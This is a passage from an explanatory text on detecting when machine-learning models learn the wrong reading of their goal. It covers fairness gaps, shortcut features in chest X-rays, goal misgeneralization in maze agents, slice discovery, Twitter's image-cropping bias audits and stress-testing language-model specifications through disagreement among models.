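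In the earlier example, the clinic referred patients with a 70% risk of illness but not those with a 10% risk. Its error rates were 12% for group A and 20% for group B, although the risk estimates were correct for both. The rates differed because half of group B had the higher risk, compared with a tenth of group A, and 30% of decisions at that risk are wrong, compared with 10% at the lower risk. Without more information about the patients, nobody could reduce group B's error rate, and the clinic could equalise the rates only by making worse decisions for group A.

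#### Choosing what to hold constant

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to work out which comparisons make sense.

| How the groups differ | Example | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People's features differ, but the same features imply the same risk | One group is older, and age has the same effect in both | The features |
| The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both | A disease is more common in one group but produces the same signs on an X-ray | The outcome |
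| The same features imply different risks, or the outcome looks different | Two people with identical records have different risks because of something unrecorded | Neither alone, but the predicted risk does if the model is the best possible for each group |

The first two rows apply to models that do not receive the group as an input. An evaluator can test whether the first row fits by training one model with the group as an input and one without it. If the features contain everything relevant, the outcome is conditionally independent of the group given those features, so adding the group should not improve predictions. If the model with the group predicts clearly better, the first row does not fit.

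Weighted estimates show how much of a gap a particular difference explains. Let V be whatever the evaluator wants to hold constant, such as age or predicted risk. They weight each person in the whole population by the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a, and the evaluator calculates

T = (average result in group a) − (average result in the weighted population).

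In the clinic example, 600 of the 2,000 people have a 70% risk, and 500 of those 600 belong to group B, so each of the 600 gets a weight of 500/600. The 1,400 people with a 10% risk each get a weight of 500/1,400. The weighted population is then split evenly between the two risk levels, as group B is, and the weighted error rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. T is zero, so the distribution of risk fully explains group B's higher error rate.

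T can understate a problem when the group is a large part of the population. If 40% of the decisions about high-risk people in group B were wrong, instead of 30%, T would be only 0.8 percentage points, because most high-risk people in the comparison are in group B.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn that the method can hide the faults of a poor model. If a model doesn't use group membership and the same features imply the same risk in every group, any gap will disappear when the features are held constant, however bad the model is. So a gap that disappears after weighting may still come from a wrong reading.

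#### Income and health insurance

Pfohl and colleagues tried these checks on census survey data from California. One task was to predict whether working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. In the data, 50% of White people and 20% of Hispanic people did. The other task was to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, which 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had.

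Adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only slightly, and differences in features such as occupation and education explained more of the performance gaps. In the insurance task, it improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded features but different backgrounds evidently had different chances of being insured. An evaluator should therefore look for missing information in the insurance data before concluding that the model learned the wrong rule.

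The income model's probabilities were also inaccurate for a combined "Other" group, which made up less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small size may have been responsible. One dataset can therefore show both a difference between groups and the effects of scarce data.

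#### People missing from the data

Selection bias can hide a gap completely. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of negative cases from both groups, but only 50% of positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. Suppose that 40% of people with certain features are truly positive in both groups. Among those who appear in the data, the share is then

0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 29%

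in one group and 17% in the other. A model could learn these figures perfectly and pass every calibration check on the selected data, while underestimating the risk in both groups and doing so more severely in one.

Tests on the selected data alone cannot reveal this, so the evaluator has to find out how people came to be included. An ideal model would still give correct probabilities for the full population if inclusion depended only on features the model uses, but not if inclusion depended on both the outcome and the group, as in the simulation. Collecting outcomes for a random sample of the people left out would show how far off the estimates are.

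#### Base rates in chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines the model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was right on 83% of images from Black patients, compared with 87% overall. But it detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, and its AUC was 0.86 both for Black patients and overall. The lower accuracy therefore does not show that the model was worse at recognising the condition in Black patients.

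The automatically discovered subgroups differed much more. The share of images with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61%, but the share of those cases the model detected also ranged from 10% to 98%, which base rates alone would not explain. In the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, the model called nearly every image positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly called only 2% of the other images negative. As with the skin images, grouping by prediction may explain this pattern. Two other subgroups had similar recorded characteristics but detection rates 24 percentage points apart, and Bissoto and colleagues could not find the reason.

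### A difference between men and women that came from chest drains

Models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays often perform differently for men and women. Earlier studies found that the gap remained when the training data was balanced by sex, and that breast shadows did not explain it. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used slice discovery to look for another cause.

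In the slices where the model did worst, the proportion of X-rays with a chest drain differed from the average. According to the paper, reliance on drains would produce the opposite difference, so the slices alone are weak evidence that the model relied on drains. But the model was consistently more confident that a lung had collapsed when a drain was present, whatever the patient's sex or true condition. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain.

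Olesen and colleagues then compared men and women in a test set where drains were equally common in both. The difference in AUC was highly significant in the original test set (p < 0.001) but not in the balanced one (p > 0.1). Drains probably account for much of the gap, so the breakdown by sex seems to have revealed a wrong reading based on drains. Some difference between men and women may remain, though, and the slices also differed in other illnesses.

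The same approach suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among X-rays without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the sampled images from the worst slice and 10% from the best. Among those with the condition, cables appeared in 50% from the worst slice and 99% from the best. Both the false positives and the missed cases fit the reading "find ECG cables". The evidence is less complete than for drains, because non-experts labelled the images and the sample was 100 per slice.

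### Retraining with other random seeds

If the training data fit more than one reading of the goal, another training run may produce a model with a different reading. In earlier work, agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as if they had learned the goal's colour instead of its shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested whether such preferences vary between training runs, using more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze.

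Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Someone who tested a single agent with a green line might have concluded that it had learned the shape.

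The more likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green values. In a version with black backgrounds, agents that had to choose between a red and a green line split roughly evenly. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The list of possible readings, "follow the colour" and "follow the shape", was therefore incomplete, and some agents' behaviour remained unexplained.

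Retraining shows which readings the data and training method allow, but the evaluator still has to test the existing model to find out which one it learned. If all the retrained models follow reading B, something in the data, labels or architecture probably favours it. If some follow A and others follow B, the training process did not determine which reading a model learns. If each model makes different mistakes with no clear pattern, scarce data is a more likely cause of the gap.

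A few seeds can miss unusual outcomes. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, ten training runs would have about a 2% chance of producing such an agent. Settings other than the seed, such as the number of layers, also matter. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues' one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule with any seed they tried.

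Some training runs never settle on a rule. In the language experiments from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), accuracy on ordinary data was stable, but in some runs accuracy on disputed inputs kept swinging as the model moved between competing rules. Evaluators should therefore test several saved versions from late in training to check whether the reading is stable.

### Whether slices lead people to the right explanation

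Most of these checks start with someone's guess about what the failures have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery helps people guess correctly. They applied two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen mistakes.

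The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, without knowing which method had produced them, and described where they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses. To check a hypothesis, the researchers collected photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general.

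The researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136 hypotheses. Of the hypotheses formed with Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. The researchers found the photographs with CLIP, which Domino also uses to group images, and this could have given Domino an advantage.

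Hypotheses based on coherent-looking slices were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a participant's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. The algorithms select for errors, so a slice might show 20 trains that the model missed at night even if it detects most trains at night. Participants also interpreted the same slice differently, and all three people who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases.

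Later tools emphasize checking hypotheses more. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a method that tries to find every example matching a description, so that an evaluator can measure the model on the complete slice. Zhang and colleagues' method, GH-ESD, also tests written hypotheses. But there is less new evidence about whether people reach correct conclusions. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), for example, four practitioners chose which of two tools they preferred, and nobody checked whether their explanations were right.

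### What to show before naming a reading

Before writing "the model learned reading B", an evaluator should show that:

1. On new disputed inputs, balanced so that B requires each answer equally often, the model gives B's answer about as reliably as it gives the right answer on agreed inputs.
2. Independent annotators agree on what each reading requires for these inputs.
3. In paired edits, changing the feature that B uses changes the output as B predicts, while changing the feature that A uses does not.
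4. The model still follows B on inputs where other plausible readings require a different answer.

The claim then applies to the tested version of the model and to similar inputs. To claim that the training process generally produces reading B, the evaluator also needs results from retrained models. If only the first two conditions hold, they can still report that the model's outputs matched B in, say, 170 of 200 disputed cases. If they found only a lower score on a slice, they should report the score and list the causes they have not ruled out.

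## Why a dimension nobody named can escape every one of these tests

All of the checks so far start from something that a person chose beforehand, and it is easy to leave out the thing that matters. In an example from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, the training photographs show black dogs, and cats that are white or brown. A classifier can separate these animals perfectly by colour, and it will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. An evaluator who has never thought about fur colour would need the following to find this rule:

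| Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Disaggregated evaluation | A column that records fur colour, and correct labels |
| Slice discovery | White dogs with correct labels, and an embedding that represents colour |
| Behavioural tests | A row of tests for dogs of different colours |
| Counterfactual pairs | The idea of recolouring a dog |

Slice discovery is the only method here that does not require someone to think of colour. But its benchmark successes mostly involve planted slices, where researchers had already made sure that the data and labels could reveal the problem. Outside a benchmark, the labels, the sample or the embedding may hide a problem.

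### When the labels follow the same reading as the model

A search for errors finds places where the model disagrees with the scoring outcome. Suppose the annotators of the cow and camel photographs had labelled them by background. A cow on sand would be labelled "camel", a model that follows the background would answer "camel", and the loss would be zero. If the model also makes random mistakes on 4% of all photographs, its recorded error rate is 4% both on the disputed photographs, where animal and background conflict, and on the rest, so the disputed photographs do not form an error slice, however large the dataset.

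This is common because developers usually train and test a model on labels from the same source. For example, checking the health-risk score's spending predictions for errors could not have shown that the score underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The problem is less severe if the labels are inconsistent. Suppose the annotators labelled 90% of the disputed photographs by background and 10% by animal. Leaving random mistakes aside, a model that follows the background has a recorded error rate of 10% on these photographs, which a search might detect. A model that follows the animal has a recorded error rate of 90%, so a search would probably report these photographs first. Anyone looking at them would see cows that the model had called cows and the annotators had called camels. Evaluators can look for faulty labels by training a second model on labels from another source and examining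 the inputs where the two models disagree.

Complaints can also reveal errors that the developer's labels hide, because users judge an output by what they wanted. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial biases in an image-captioning system. After the release, the team learned that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". If annotators had used "church" for every place of worship, the team's own scores would have counted these captions as correct.

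People can only complain about what they notice, though. A user can see a wrong caption, but a patient passed over because of the health-risk score would not know that a healthier patient had scored higher. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also points out that some behaviour becomes harmful, or recognisably harmful, only in a particular context. Incident reports should therefore record what the system did, what the person expected and what they were using it for. The person's expectation may be a reading of the goal that nobody had listed.

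### When two features never separate in the test data

If every dog in a test set is black and no cat is, "dog" and "black" describe the same photographs. The two rules give the same answers in every part of the set, however an evaluator divides it, so no breakdown can distinguish them.

Chance alone can produce such a test set. If one input in 1,000 is disputed, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 contains no disputed inputs is

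(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

The test therefore misses all the disputed inputs 37% of the time. A sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but one is seldom enough. A model that makes random errors on 4% of inputs would make about 120 errors in that sample, and a single disputed input would not stand out among them. For a 95% chance of at least 20 disputed inputs, the evaluator needs a sample of about 28,000.

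#### Paying people to find confident mistakes

People can find rare failures by deliberately looking for them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied filters that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. They assumed that fewer than one page in 1,000 contained hate speech and that a filter missed 5% of those pages. Someone checking pages at random would then have to read about 20,000 to find one the filter missed.

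Evaluators often save effort by checking only the cases where a model is least certain. This finds known unknowns, which are errors made with low confidence. Attenberg and colleagues looked for unknown unknowns, which are errors made with high confidence. They offered online workers a small payment for submitting web addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for a page that a web filter misclassified. The bonus grew with the filter's confidence, and separate human judges checked the pages.

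In the first versions, workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, and some submitted random pages and insisted the filter was wrong. Many also sent in harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The final version showed workers the filter's output immediately and made finding each kind of error a separate task.

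The filter was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages probably overstate the effort saved, since workers could see the filter's answer and discard a page before submitting it. The severity of the errors is stronger evidence. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the filter was 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless, whereas most errors from the sample were near misses.

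The errors also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified others accurately but did poorly on the errors from the random sample. The workers had evidently found kinds of page that the usual procedure missed. However, the study assumed that nobody would dispute whether a page contained hate speech. If the judges share the filter's reading of the goal, they will reject the pages that could reveal that reading.

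#### Collecting data from other places

Features that always occur together in one place may not do so in another. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which models use satellite data to identify types of land cover, such as grassland. A model trained on locations outside Africa was right 75.9% of the time on new data from outside Africa, but only 58.3% of the time on African locations. Adding climate data raised accuracy outside Africa to 76.6% but lowered it in Africa to 54.8%. A team that tested only on locations outside Africa would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop in Africa.

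An evaluator can discover this drop without naming a feature, but the drop does not show which feature is responsible. Unfamiliar or harder cases could also have caused it. The evaluator still has to compare the errors at the two sites and propose an explanation.

A new site is useful only if it differs from the original in the practice the model relies on. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs after inserting a drain, a model that looks for the drain will score well there too. Sites with different equipment, patients and routines are therefore better choices than sites that closely resemble the original.

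### When the embedding leaves the dimension out

Suppose a moderation model treats capital letters as a sign of abuse, and an evaluator clusters comments with a network that first converts all text to lower case. "GREAT GOAL" and "great goal" get the same embedding, so they always end up in the same cluster.

To see how completely this can hide a problem, suppose that 10% of harmless comments are in capitals, whatever their subject. The model wrongly removes half of these and 4% of the others. Clusters that depend only on the embedding will all contain about 10% capitals, apart from chance variation, and the model's error rate in each will be about

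0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 4% = 8.6%.

No cluster looks worse than any other, although one kind of comment has an error rate of 50%.

The evaluator could still find the problem by reading the mistakes. About 58% of the harmless comments that the model removed are in capitals, compared with 10% of all harmless comments, and most readers would notice. Methods that group inputs partly by label and prediction, such as Domino, can also put these mistakes together. So a poor embedding keeps clustering by similarity from finding the problem, but not every search that uses errors. If the labels also hide the errors, neither reading the mistakes nor grouping them will work.

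Lakkaraju and colleagues state this limit openly. Their algorithm searches for unknown unknowns on the assumption that the available features can describe them. Without such features, they note, no learning algorithm would do better than a blind search. Their method has two stages:

1. It takes the inputs that the model confidently placed in a chosen class and divides them into groups with similar features and confidence. Each group has a short description made of feature values.
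2. It repeatedly picks a group, draws an input from it and asks a person for the true label. A bandit algorithm, which balances returning to productive groups against trying neglected ones, decides where to look next.

They tested the method on film-review sentences, on sentences that were either subjective or objective, on Amazon reviews, and on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. For the photographs, they trained the model on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The search could obtain labels for up to 20% of the inputs the model classified confidently. It soon selected few white cats, which had appeared in the training data, and many white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which had not. On the photographs, the full method did better than sampling at random, choosing the cases where the model was least confident, or choosing the photographs that least resembled the training data.

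This success depended on the researchers describing each photograph by the small patches of image it contained, because patches of white fur differ from patches of black fur. If the features had recorded only the animal's outline, the groups could not have separated white dogs from black ones. A person also supplied the true labels, so the search would miss any disputed input on which that person shared the model's reading. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) later combined crowdsourcing with a bandit algorithm in a single search.

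Explanation tools, which try to show what a trained model relied on, are not a reliable substitute. According to *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022), developers can use extra labels to counter a shortcut they know about, but explanations often fail to reveal an unknown one.

### When the data cannot show which feature was intended

Even with good labels, plenty of disputed inputs and a rich embedding, the data may not show which feature the model ought to use. Some training methods try to identify that feature by comparing environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. They assume that the right feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a misleading feature's relation to it varies. If the dataset records which environment each example came from, an algorithm can look for the stable feature.

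Lin and colleagues proved that, without further information or assumptions, an algorithm cannot do this after someone has merged the data and discarded the environment labels. Their example has two features, which one can think of as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in two imaginary worlds.

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
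|---|---|---|
| World 1, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| World 1, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| World 1, merged | 75% | 85% |
| World 2, first environment | 80% | 85% |
| World 2, second environment | 70% | 85% |
| World 2, merged | 75% | 85% |

The stable feature is shape in world 1 and colour in world 2, but the merged data are identical. In both worlds, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only colour matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the merged data cannot distinguish the two worlds, so whichever feature it prefers will be wrong in one of them. By the general theorem, any merged data of this kind could also have come from a different process with different stable features.

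Lin and colleagues also built both worlds with images of digits. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which receives the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

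Ordinary training relied on colour in both worlds, and EIIL relied on shape in both. Someone who tried EIIL only in the first world might have concluded that it could discover the right feature by itself.

#### What extra information has to provide

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. It divides the data into parts according to Z and trains one shared predictor to minimise

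overall loss + λ × Σₖ (loss of the shared predictor in part k − loss of the best predictor for part k).

The second term is a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is large if the shared predictor uses a feature whose meaning changes from part to part, because a separate predictor for each part would then do much better. ZIN chooses the division that makes this penalty as large as possible, to expose unstable features.

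The method depends on two conditions. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve when predicting the label Y from X. Let Xᵥ be the stable features, Xₛ a misleading feature, and ρ(Z) a division of the data based on Z.

- For every possible division, H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ). Once the stable features are known, Z must reveal nothing more about the label.
- For each misleading feature, at least one division must make H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | Xₛ) by a fixed positive amount. The relation between that feature and the label must therefore vary with Z.

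Under some technical assumptions, these conditions are enough for the method to find the stable features, and it fails if either is broken. The time a photograph was taken may meet both conditions, but a direct cause or effect of the label does not. In the land-cover task, ZIN reached 66.1% on African locations when Z was the location and 62.5% when Z was the climate. The researchers say the second figure was lower because climate itself contains information about land cover, which breaks the first condition.

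Nobody has to name the misleading feature, but someone must have recorded a variable along which it changes. In one test, ZIN had to recognise smiling in celebrity photographs, where the researchers had made smiling correlate with gender. ZIN did not receive gender. When it received one additional attribute, its worst accuracy across the test environments was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which smiling can make more prominent, so this choice of attributes may have broken the first condition. An evaluator cannot check this from the data alone, because the condition refers to the features they are trying to identify.

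The theorem rules out an algorithm that can always tell, from inputs and labels alone, that a model uses the wrong feature. Evaluators can still test for features they have thought of. In the merged digits, shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of cases, so anyone who has thought of both features can easily see which one a model follows. If the task is to read digits, they also know that shape is right.

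Stability is also only a proxy for what people want. If chest drains accompany collapsed lungs equally often in every hospital, a method that looks for stable features may keep the drain as a predictor.

### How Twitter's users tested its image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photographs automatically for its previews. The system used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. The company had trained the model on eye-tracking records, and the system centred each crop on the highest-scoring point.

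Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company joined two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. It did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: White and Black, White and Indian, White and Asian, and male and female. It found no racial or gender bias.

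In September 2020, a white researcher posted a screenshot of a video call in which Zoom had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face and erased him. Twitter's preview showed only the white man. Shen and colleagues recount that other users then tested the cropping algorithm and built on each other's results. Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported on an image of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell whose preview showed McConnell. Users also raised concerns that the crops sometimes favoured women's bodies over their heads. In one news picture of two women and two men, Twitter cropped out both women's heads.

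Single examples could not show whether there was a pattern. When DW tried photographs of the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, the crop hid Cruise, and other users also got mixed results. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs, but that was still too few to detect a modest difference.

#### What the company then measured

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, sampling 10,000 pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The model selected white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reported overall differences from an even split of 8 points in favour of women and 4 points in favour of white people.

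The earlier test had therefore covered race and gender, but it was too small. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the true rates had been 54% for white faces and 58% for women, the test would have had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference from 50% for race and a 60% chance for gender. The later test's margin of 1 point accounts only for the random choice of pairs. One of the four groups had just 213 photographs, so the results for other photographs could differ by more.

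The dimension the early test didn't name may have been the background. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining it to another, the racial gap among men reversed and the gap among women shrank, while the gender gap remained. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, which contrast more with light skin. In the user's 92 trials, which had a plain white background, the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues regard contrast as only a possible explanation.

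The choice of photographs also affected the findings about women's bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 tall photographs of each gender and found that the model cropped away from the head in at most three per group, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, found such crops worryingly common in full-body photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops. Both results can be right, because a sample with few logo backdrops will rarely show what the model does with them.

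#### Questioning the goal itself

A saliency model can predict eye movements accurately and still crop out the person the user wanted to show. Scoring it against more eye-tracking data would not reveal this, because the labels and the model both equate "the most important part of the picture" with where people look. Yee and colleagues argue that equal rates for every group would not solve the problem either, because the test would still rest on the assumption that an algorithm can predict an acceptable crop for any image.

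Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own images. In May 2021 its phone app began showing photographs of standard proportions in full. The cropping algorithm remained in use on the website, for thumbnails and for posts with several images, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

In August 2021 the company offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms in the published model. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner edited faces and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and emojis with lighter skin. In a separate test, Verő's *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* compared pictures from richer and poorer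 households and found that the model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms. Twitter's four comparisons before launch had covered race and gender, but not age, weight, script, emojis or household income.

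## Getting models to propose the missing dimensions

The outsiders who tested Twitter's cropping algorithm thought of features that the company had not tested, such as age and script. Recent methods try to get ideas like these from models. Some compare several models and look for inputs on which they disagree, since the models may be following different readings of the goal. Others use a language model, called a proposer, to suggest features or objectives that might explain another model's behaviour, and then test its suggestions. Both approaches only produce candidates. Someone still has to decide whether the model should be using a feature that these methods find, because data alone may not show which feature people intended, as in the merged digits example.

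### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues designed their method, DivDis, for data like the cow and camel photographs, where several rules fit the same labels. It trains a neural network with several heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared earlier layers. Each head makes its own prediction for every input. Besides the labelled training data, the method needs unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier. Training minimises

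Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the labels. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's predictions reveal about the other's. R(fᵢ) penalises a head whose predicted label frequencies differ greatly from those the developer expects, which stops it from giving every unlabelled input the same label. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

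The heads' predictions need to have low mutual information, not just disagree, because two heads that always give opposite answers still rely on the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, knowing one prediction does not help to guess the other, so the mutual information is zero. If the two heads always agree or always disagree, it has its maximum value of log 2, or about 0.69.

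This works well only if the unlabelled data contains plenty of disputed inputs, although nobody has to know which ones they are. If only 4% of the photographs show an unusual combination, the mutual information between an animal head and a background head is about 0.53. That is not much lower than for two identical heads, so training pushes less strongly towards this pair.

After training, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, but a single label was sometimes enough. Labelling randomly chosen inputs also works, but it wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. A person can also choose a head without new labels by checking which image regions each head relies on.

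Someone evaluating an existing model will find the inputs on which the heads disagree more useful than the chosen head, which is a new classifier. The evaluator can see that most of these inputs show cows on sand, and run the existing model on them.

But two heads represent at most two rules, and the data may allow many more. In a simple test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, which together covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. Photographs allow a much greater variety of rules, and the heads may all miss the one that the existing model uses.

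### Language models that interpret a specification differently

Developers often write down how a language model should behave in a document called a model specification, and use it in training. If the document is ambiguous or its principles conflict, models may settle on different readings of it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used disagreement between existing models to look for such problems:

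1. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. For "task adherence" and "business optimization", a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. The models also rewrote each request to favour one value or the other, which made it harder to give a neutral answer. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, the researchers had more than 410,000, from which they identified a varied set of 300,000.
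4. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
5. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). An automated process then matched each model's answer to a point on this scale.

The disagreement on a request x is the larger of two standard deviations,

D(x) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

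Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on the first value and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on the second. The standard deviations are about 2.3 and 0.9, so D is 2.3. The researchers counted disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the models.

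#### Whether disagreement points to a fault in the specification

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and classed each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table is based on 1,000 requests.

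| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers were most interested in the last row. If five models give very different answers, a clear specification should normally allow at least one of them. If it allows none, its principles may contradict each other. In one example, giving potentially risky information broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions", because the user might have been doing legitimate research.

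But the rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence of faulty specifications than it seems, because failures of every kind were more common in the sample with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. Among requests on which at least one model failed, all five failed on 4.6% in the random sample and 6.2% in the high-disagreement sample. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find requests on which some model breaks its specification, but someone has to read the request, the answers and the relevant principles to tell whether the specification itself is at fault.

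Models can also disagree when all their answers pass. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested legal alternatives, but the judges classed every answer as compliant. The specification evidently did not settle how helpful a refusal should be.

#### The judges also have to interpret the goal

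The three judges often disagreed with each other. On 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of the answers on average. Since they flagged about 40% of answers overall, they would have agreed on about 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

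(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so this is moderate agreement. The choice of judge therefore makes a large difference. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counted as a failure.

The judges' disagreements can point to rival readings. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one with no false statements. o3 judged this compliant, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. "Be factually accurate" can mean "state nothing false" or "leave out nothing essential", and the request is a disputed input because a response can satisfy the first reading but not the second.

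#### When all the models share a reading

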